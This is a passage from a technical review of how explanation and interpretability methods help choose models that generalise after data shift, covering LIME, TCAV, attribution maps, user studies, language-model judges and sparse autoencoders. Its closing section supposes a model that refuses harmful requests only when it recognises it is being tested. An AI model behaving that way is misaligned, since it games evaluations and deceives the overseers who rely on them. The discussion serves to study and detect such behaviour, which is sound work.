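where *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* stands for the layer's activations and *h* is the score for "water bird" as a function of them. *S* is positive if moving the activations towards "water" raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of water-bird photographs with a positive *S*. Because random photographs also produce a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

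The score counts only the sign of *S*. A candidate with a score of 0.95 for water may respond to it weakly but consistently, while one with 0.80 responds strongly in most photographs. TCAV scores can therefore show that two candidates both use a concept without showing which relies on it more.

Training-example ranking explains a prediction by listing the training examples that influenced it most. Influence functions, the usual method, estimate how much the model's loss on a test example would change if a given training example had more weight in training. If the most influential examples for a tagged X-ray all have the same tag, the model probably uses the tag.

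### People choosing between two models

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested model selection with a simulated expert. They took book and DVD reviews labelled positive or negative and added ten artificial features. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped predict the class. They then trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) until the two forests in a pair were within 0.1 percentage points of each other in validation accuracy but at least 5 points apart in test accuracy.

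The simulated expert marked every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations it received, then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on marked features. Over 800 runs, it chose the better forest more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. Choosing examples by coverage helped most when the expert saw only a few. With a gradient-based method, the expert did little better than chance. The simulated expert never overlooked an artificial feature or marked a useful one by mistake, so the experiment shows that LIME's explanations contained the necessary information, but not that a person would notice it.

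A second experiment used real people and two text classifiers that sort documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Ribeiro and colleagues trained both on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts. For one, they first removed many features that would not generalise, such as words from the message headers. They measured OOD accuracy on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
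|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher in-distribution accuracy, by 5.4 points, so choosing by that measure would select it. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, 100 for each version of the experiment. Each person compared explanations of up to six words for six documents and said which classifier would do better in the real world. People were good at picking the better, cleaned classifier in every version, and best when LIME explained examples chosen for coverage.

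This task suits the method unusually well. The original classifier's explanations contained words like "Posting" and "Host", which anyone can see have nothing to do with religion. The two classifiers also differed in which words they relied on, and those are what the explanations list.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Twelve students had already mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature before seeing the explanations, and 25 did so afterwards. The students didn't judge a good classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how often explanations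 would lead people to reject a good one.

### When the expert doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations still help when nobody has identified the shortcut. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the added signal (the shortcut models) and which relied on none of these signals (the normal models).

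They then compared explanations using three measures:

| Measure | Explanations compared | Meaning of high similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | The shortcut model's, on images with the signal, and an ideal one that points only to the signal | The method exposes a shortcut when the user examines the right images |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | The shortcut model's and the normal model's, on images without the signal | The user has nothing unusual to notice |
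| False alarm (FAM) | The normal model's and the shortcut model's, on images with the signal | The normal model looks as if it used the shortcut |

For attribution maps, they measured similarity with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for bone age:

| Method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: CCM | Tag: FAM | Blur: K-SSD |
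|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but none clearly highlighted the blur. On X-rays without the tag, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same maps for both kinds of model. The other three produced maps that were only weakly similar, so a developer comparing two candidates might see that they differ, but couldn't tell from the maps that the difference involved a tag or which model relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users can't reliably detect an unknown signal with any of the methods.

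TCAV distinguished the shortcut models from the normal ones when Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but it did poorly with the blur. They also tested six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine to judge bone age, and the scores for these did not differ detectably between the two kinds of model. An expert who tested only medically relevant concepts would therefore have had no reason to suspect the tag.

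Training-example ranking responded to all three signals. For an image containing the signal, the training images that most influenced a shortcut model more often contained it too. But a larger share of them also came from the correct class, which a user could easily mistake for a good sign. Automatic concept discovery, which cuts images into segments and looks for recurring ones, isolated the tag in only 25% of images and did not work for stripes or blur.

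Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups received a hint about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Shortcut model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Shortcut model, hint |
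|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants did not clearly reject the shortcut models with any method when they worked without the hint. When they were given a correct hint, those using TCAV rejected the models only if the signal was visible, and those using attribution maps or training examples still did not reject them.

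Explanations may still help someone choose between two models, since that requires only ranking them, not firmly rejecting one. Participants without a hint gave the shortcut model a median rating one point below the normal model's on a five-point scale when they had SmoothGrad or TCAV, and no lower than the normal model's when they saw only predictions. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, and the study did not test a direct choice between two models.

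Ribeiro and colleagues' participants may have done so much better because they compared two classifiers directly and saw explanations made up of readable words. In the wolf experiment, many had already guessed the shortcut, which may also have helped. Adebayo and colleagues similarly point out that earlier successes with explanations often involved signals that the researchers knew or suspected in advance.

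### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often contain evidence of an unknown shortcut, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart, using explanations from 70 networks in each group. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. A score of 50% means the classifier found no useful information.

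The networks recognised shapes in simple computer-generated images, either flat (dSprites) or three-dimensional (3dshapes). The shortcut was a small square, a stripe, or random noise over the whole image.

| Images and shortcut | Attribution maps | Training-example ranking | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
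| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All of these scores are above chance. On the 3D shapes, attribution maps gave at least 98% accuracy even for images that lacked the shortcut and came from classes the shortcut had never appeared with. Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in those maps that a person could use. The concept extraction in the last column is a different method from TCAV, so its low scores don't contradict the user study's result.

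They also criticise Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures for being hard to interpret and for using different units for different kinds of explanation. In a test with made-up attribution maps, K-SSD was 1.000 for perfect maps and 0.965 for pure noise. The trained classifier's accuracy separated the two much more clearly, at 82.3% for the perfect maps and 51.2% for the noise.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured how visible a shortcut is in an explanation, and whether people without special training in that shortcut can use the explanation. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the explanation contains any information about the shortcut. Their classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that same shortcut was known. A developer who could build such a training set would already know what the shortcut was, and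 could test the candidate models for it with far less work by adding it to some images and calculating the spurious score. Nobody has shown that a classifier trained on some shortcuts can recognise an entirely different one, which would help developers find shortcuts they don't suspect.

### False alarms and confirmation bias

Attribution maps can also make a model appear to rely on a feature it ignores. Adebayo and colleagues compared models' maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For dog breeds, input-gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.76 for the normal models, which ignored the tag, and 0.71 for the shortcut models, which relied on it. An expert who rejects every candidate whose map highlights the tag could therefore reject a model that ignores it.

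Some methods are prone to this because their maps depend too little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that methods like Guided Backpropagation are insensitive to what a network's later layers have learned. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that attribution maps from networks with random weights can look similar to those from trained ones. Before asking an expert to read any maps, a developer can randomise a candidate model's weights and drop any method whose maps barely change.

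A hint makes false alarms more dangerous, because someone who expects to find a tag will probably take a highlighted tag as proof. It may also cause general doubt. Among participants who saw only predictions, those with a hint gave the normal model a median of 3 and the shortcut model 4. The hint seems to have made them more suspicious of the normal model, although this could be chance. One safeguard is to include a model that has already passed an editing test for the suspected feature. If the expert rejects that model too, the marks are not good evidence against the others.

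Confirmation bias can also lead an expert to accept a bad model, since an expert who sees the bird highlighted may stop checking. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they see this as a reason to trust the network more, because the mistake was understandable. The same reaction could lead an expert to excuse a candidate model's errors that will become common after the data shift.

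Even accurate background information can mislead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model's predictions of whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. One group saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

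All the extra information was correct, but none of it showed which features the model used. People who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. Nobody in any group fully identified the features behind the predictions. The accuracy figure of 93.7% was lower than the 94.8% achievable by predicting that everyone would pass. The study did not test LIME or attribution maps, but its results are a good reason not to show the expert accuracy figures or decorative charts.

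### Explanations that look right but are unfaithful

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computes. An expert can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but not faithfulness. Suppose a model identifies birds by the background, but its written explanation for identifying a duck cites webbed feet. An ornithologist would accept this explanation, but the model would still misidentify birds at a zoo, where the backgrounds are different.

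The problem is greatest for language models, which can explain their own answers in fluent prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. It also notes that an explanation can be faithful when the answer is wrong. A faithful account of bad reasoning is more useful for choosing a model than a plausible invented explanation, but an expert who rates explanations by how sensible they sound would prefer the invented one.

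Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because nobody can observe a model's reasons. The conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this difficulty by applying LIME to simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so that the correct explanation was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is strong evidence that LIME is faithful to small text classifiers, but weaker evidence for large networks, where a linear approximation may fit poorly even close to the example.

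### How practitioners use these tools

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Many said that comparing models was essential to understanding them, but there seemed to be no established method or common set of tools for it. To check a single model, practitioners commonly built test cases with known answers, looked for unusual inputs, and ranked features by importance.

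Many had tried LIME or SHAP, another attribution method, but were generally uneasy about them. One data scientist in finance said that LIME gave very different results on each run, depending on the random seed and the features included. A developer can repeat each explanation with several seeds and show the expert only the features that recur. Otherwise, two candidate models may appear to use different features because LIME sampled different variations of the input.

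A consultant found that the most important features were usually obvious and that the fifth or sixth was often more revealing. Short explanations may therefore omit the features that distinguish two good candidates. If both bird classifiers rely mainly on shape but one also uses the water, a list of the top two or three features could look the same for both.

Hong and colleagues use the term "model breakers" for the people who look for faults in a model, including subject experts, product managers and legal auditors, who may know little about machine learning. Several data scientists had trouble judging what model breakers did not know and explaining a model in terms they could use. Some companies asked subject experts before training began which features should matter and why. Asking this early is also useful for model selection, because an expert who lists the acceptable features before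 seeing any explanation has less opportunity to rationalise what a model does.

### Language models as judges

Having language models read the explanations would save experts time, but plausible text can sway the models too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models that accept images and text to judge answers to questions about pictures. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown without an explanation and 29.7% of the same answers when a plain justification accompanied them. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate slightly further, and deliberately persuasive arguments misled the judges no more than plain justifications did.

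The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or merely more lenient, Cai and colleagues used a measure of discrimination:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{wrong answers rejected}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{right answers rejected}).$$

Applying this to the average rates gives about 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them. The judges became more lenient with explanations, but their ability to discriminate did not clearly change. A developer who compares candidates this way should therefore show explanations for all of them or for none, because showing them for only one would give it an unfair advantage. The judges varied in leniency, and the content of the explanation had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions.

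In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) tested whether judges notice when an explanation is about the wrong features. In their system, language models study the errors of a simple predictor, write a formula to correct them, and explain it in words. One task was to use the amounts of the ingredients in a test-tube mixture to predict how much protein it would produce. Rezaei and Krishnan randomly swapped the ingredients' names and left the numbers unchanged.

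Even with the wrong column names, the system wrote fluent biochemical explanations. In one run it described a synergy between NAD and spermidine, as it had with the correct names, although the columns held folinic acid and a buffer called HEPES. Its formulas raised the predictions' R² from 0.412 to 0.487, compared with 0.648 when the names were correct. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that the accompanying explanation is right.

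Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. On ten explanations with swapped names, their average plausibility rating fell from 3.9 to 2.4, while readability hardly changed. On a larger set of 100, each judge flagged between 55 and 69 as inconsistent with the true ingredients, and two human raters who were not biochemists flagged 80. Only three of the original five runs had produced explanations that contradicted the true ingredients, so some of the flags may be false alarms, and the higher human figure does not prove that people were more accurate.

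The swap is also a useful check on any judge, human or machine. If the judge's ratings stay the same after a developer exchanges the names of two features, the judge is probably rating the prose rather than the model's use of those features.

It is safer to give a language model a task whose answer the developer can check. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge reads an explanation and predicts how the explained model will answer an altered version of the question. Among explanations based on attributions, naming the single most influential sentence helped the judge most. Rewriting the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose gave only very small gains. This test measures how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour, which is closer to what a developer needs than a plausibility rating.

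Language models can also help find features to add to the list of suspects. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the parts of recordings that best explained a classifier's decisions and had several audio-language models describe them. Another language model then listed the recurring concepts. On data with controlled spurious correlations, this method reliably revealed learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. A person still has to decide which concepts are spurious, since laughter and applause often occur together. The developer can then add laughter to recordings that have neither sound and see which candidate models start to predict applause.

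## Predicting behaviour on new data from model internals

Researchers can measure a pattern inside each model on familiar data, use it to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar data, and count how often the predictions are right. An attribution map instead requires an expert to judge whether what it highlights will matter on new data.

### Brackets that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

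| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Training and validation |
| ((() | False | False | Training and validation |
|)( | True | False | OOD test only |

The networks had one to three layers with two or four attention heads each, and differed in random seed and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All reached at least 99% validation accuracy. On 1,000 OOD strings like the last one in the table, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time.

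Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on. An accurate account of how such a network handles familiar data could therefore leave out the rule it uses on new data.

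### The attention pattern that marks nesting

An attention head is a component that determines how much each position in the input contributes to the calculation at another position. Li and colleagues looked at each head's attention from the end of the string, where the network produces its answer, to every bracket.

In the string)( the third bracket breaks the nesting rule, because by then two brackets have closed and only one has opened. If a head gives the four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 separates the violation from the other positions. In general, a head tracks violations on a string if some threshold *t* satisfies

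$$a(j) \geq t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad o(j) < c(j),$$

where *a(j)* is the attention to position *j*, and *o(j)* and *c(j)* are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to that point. A head also qualifies if it does the reverse and gives high attention to every position except the violations. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

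The search for hierarchical heads used only familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most out-of-distribution strings. Only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head, so the search missed the rest. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

The table compares this sign with two other predictors on networks held out from fitting. The scores are AUROCs for telling nesting networks from the others, where guessing gives 0.5.

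| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted the rule best when the held-out networks shared them with the other networks, but were almost useless for a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the predictor's training data. They also can't distinguish candidates that differ only in their seeds, a common situation in model selection.

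Li and colleagues tested that situation with 79 larger Transformers that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results on "The cat that doesn't bark does sleep", where the first wrongly moves "doesn't" and the second correctly moves "does". All 79 networks had perfect in-distribution accuracy.

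Here the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had one. The reported precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that about 45 of those 59 mostly followed the correct rule, compared with about 8 of the other 20. A developer who picked a network with this head would have a 76% chance of getting one that mostly followed the correct rule, up from 67% for a random pick. The head is useful evidence, but much weaker than a direct test.

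### Why a pattern can predict a rule it does not support

Li and colleagues used ablation (disabling a component and measuring what changes) to test whether the networks depend on these heads. They forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, and ablating them made networks follow the nesting rule less closely on OOD strings. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Ablating these heads made networks follow the nesting rule more closely, even though the presence of sign-matching heads predicts that a network will follow the rule.

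One likely explanation is that a head can separate violations from other positions only if the network tracks how many brackets are open. If so, the pattern is evidence that the network has the information it needs for nesting, even if this head pushes the output toward the wrong answer. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a part that malfunctions on OOD strings.

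For these results, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the OOD strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations on the OOD strings instead. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. In the question networks, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

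The effect of ablating a component on in-distribution (ID) data was also a poor predictor of its effect on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Ablation lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on OOD accuracy, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A developer who disables a suspicious component and finds no change in validation accuracy can't conclude that the component won't affect accuracy after a shift.

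### Predicting which answers will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted which of its answers would be correct. Their methods start from a proposed algorithm for the task. For example, an algorithm for deciding whether a price lies between two limits would compare the price with each limit and combine the results. The results of such steps are the algorithm's causal variables.

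The researchers first find where the model stores each variable. They copy part of the activations from one input into the model's processing of another, and adjust which part they copy until the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. They then use these locations in one of two ways.

The first method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from a new input into several familiar inputs that the model answered correctly. The combined activations are

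$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,h_{\text{familiar}} + Q^{\top}Q\,h_{\text{test}},$$

where *Q* picks out the directions that store the variable. Everything else still comes from the familiar input. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question about prices in lira, and the copied variable holds the result of the comparison. If nine of ten familiar questions in dollars now also get the answer "yes", the score is 0.9, and the model has probably computed the variable properly. If only four do, the original "yes" probably came from something else in the prompt.

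The second method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the stored activations, and uses the classifier's confidence on a new input as the score. A low score means that the input's activations lie between those for two values, or far from those for any value seen in training.

Huang and colleagues used five tasks: identifying who receives something in a sentence (IOI), checking prices (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and following instructions in a task about Harry Potter (UnlearnHP). They changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer. The table shows one of these changes per task and compares counterfactual simulation with the best of four scores based on the model's output probabilities. The last two columns are AUROCs for telling right answers from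 wrong ones.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Output confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| IOI, another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, added distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

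Counterfactual simulation had the highest score in eight of the ten shifted settings. Value probing was usually weaker. Confidence was sometimes very good but hard to rely on. One version scored 0.931 on longer UnlearnHP prompts but only 0.491 on reworded ones.

The advantage was largest where researchers understood the algorithm well. For MMLU, whose questions range from algebra to law, Huang and colleagues could use only the shared multiple-choice format, and the gain was small. Counterfactual simulation also requires one model run for each familiar input it uses, but no examples of wrong answers.

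The method assumes that whatever produced correct answers on familiar data is also right for the new data. A bird classifier that relies on the background breaks this assumption. The researchers would find "water or land" as the variable behind its correct answers, and the classifier would compute that variable just as reliably at the zoo. The method would then score the classifier's predictions highly, even though half of them would be wrong. Researchers therefore have to use knowledge of the task, and not just the model's successes, when they propose an algorithm.

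### A population of models or a single model

Huang and colleagues found that causal features were the most reliable predictors, while Li and colleagues got useful predictions from heads that did not support the rule. These findings are compatible because the two studies predicted different things. A by-product of learning a rule can be used to identify which of many networks learned it, but within one network it may be present for every input, so it can't be used to identify wrong answers. A causal role isn't enough to predict correctness either, since Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

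A developer choosing among candidate models has to compare them, but rarely has hundreds to compare. Li and colleagues could define their sign from the nesting rule alone, but they had to test many networks on OOD strings to learn that it works. For one network, a precision of 96% is the probability that a prediction based on the sign is right, if the network came from similar training. A developer could train many versions of a model that take little compute, find a sign that predicts their behaviour on a shift with known labels, and then look for it in the real candidates. This would assume that the sign predicts the same behaviour in another model and under another shift. Li and colleagues also warn that individual heads may be less informative in larger models.

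Huang and colleagues' scores rank a single model's answers, not the candidate models. Averaging each model's scores over unlabelled target data might provide a way to rank the candidates, but the experiments did not test this.

Fully understanding one model would remove the need for a population of models, but this is difficult even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo*, a collection from the AI alignment research group ARC, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that are still hard to explain completely.

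### Removing features without data that separates them

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to correct a single classifier by finding out which features it used. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in their training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

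To see what the classifier was using, they trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations **x** as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

Here **v**<sub>i</sub> is the direction that represents feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>*(**x**) is how active the feature is, and **b** is a constant. People often find features easier to interpret than single neurons, and most features are inactive for any given input. The largest dictionary in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) had 34 million features, with an average of fewer than 300 active at a time.

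Marks and colleagues call their procedure SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each of these features most, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
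4. If needed, retrain the classifier on the same training data without those features.

The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words. Removing these 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data. To check their judgement, the researchers also used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those also gave 88.5%, so in this case human judgement worked as well as labels that separate gender from profession.

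In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two larger models. Each cell gives accuracy on profession, then accuracy in the worst group.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9%, 24.4% | 69.6%, 4.1% | 70.8%, 23.4% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5%, 76.0% | 72.8%, 43.7% | 77.1%, 67.9% |
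| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1%, 89.0% | 94.2%, 92.4% | 96.0%, 90.3% |
| Probe on a few autoencoder features | 84.0%, 70.0% | 90.5%, 87.5% | 95.0%, 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0%, 91.4% | 95.1%, 91.7% | 95.7%, 90.5% |

Removing features helped much less on the larger models until the classifier was retrained, and a simple probe did almost as well on the largest model. Yin and colleagues also replaced the first step with a sparse regression, which cut the computing time on Gemma-2-9B from about 15 minutes to under two. Neither figure includes the time a person spends interpreting the features, and SHIFT produced 71 of them for that model.

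### Classifiers with identical behaviour

A developer could use the same inspection to choose a model instead of repairing one. Suppose two classifiers give the same answer to every biography in the available data, but one uses gender and the other uses profession. The problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers is to tell which is better without any labelled example on which they differ. In the hard version, the developer has no examples on which the two disagree. In the relaxed version, the developer has such examples but not the correct labels.

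The first two steps of SHIFT could help a developer choose between classifiers. The developer would list the features that matter most to each classifier, have a person interpret them, and prefer the classifier with fewer irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues inspected only one classifier, so their experiment supports this idea but doesn't test it on a choice between models.

One objection is that the researchers interpreted the features using a large general collection of text, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. They may therefore have had some data that separates gender from profession, though unlabelled. A reply is that they could have recognised a feature active on female pronouns from the nurses' biographies alone. Those biographies could not strictly rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but that would be an odd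 feature for a model to learn.

In harder cases, a list of topics is not enough to tell the features apart. For example, one classifier might label statements by whether they are true, and another by whether well-informed people believe them. The features "true" and "believed by well-informed people" would be active on almost the same texts, so a developer reading those texts would still struggle to tell which classifier relies on which feature.

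### Comparisons with simpler methods

The biographies may also have been too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* points out that an autoencoder could succeed on them by picking up individual words. In an experiment with a different language model, a classifier trained on biographies with the gendered words deleted reached 92.7% accuracy on balanced data. But deleting words works only if the developer already suspects that the classifier relies on gender, whereas a list of features might reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of.

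Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained probes to answer yes/no questions about text on 113 data sets, using either autoencoder features or the model's ordinary activations. They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options helps a developer who picks the probe with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, the developer would pick an autoencoder probe on 14 data sets, and average test performance would fall slightly. Adding autoencoder probes gave no meaningful gain when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

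Eight of the data sets had shifted test examples, such as text in another language. Autoencoder probes often generalised worse on these than logistic regression on ordinary activations. Kantamneni and colleagues then had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", the lowest-ranked feature was about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, while a third task seemed to need all eight. Feature descriptions can therefore help a little in choosing what a probe should rely on, but simple methods without autoencoders were about as good at finding spurious correlations in the data.

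Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training data. Linear probes did better and took little compute, and the team moved its effort away from basic SAE research.

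For a feature that the developer can name and label, an ordinary probe is the better first choice. But a probe can find a feature in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it, so the developer still has to change or remove the feature and see whether the model's answers change.

### When behavioural tests are not enough

Internal evidence is most valuable when nobody can write an OOD test, for example because no one can label the difficult cases. It also helps when language models can tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose one candidate always refuses harmful requests and another refuses them only when it recognises a test. The second candidate relies on signs of a test, much as a bird classifier can rely on the water behind the birds, so adding more tests that it recognises can't distinguish the two candidates.

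In principle, a developer could look for features that represent being tested, remove them, and check whether the candidate starts to accept harmful requests. This kind of removal can work for gender, as the biographies show, but gender is easy to recognise in text. In the bracket experiments, removing a component had very different effects on familiar and unfamiliar data, which is a reason for caution. If the candidate's behaviour doesn't change, the developer may have missed the relevant feature, or another part of the model may have compensated.

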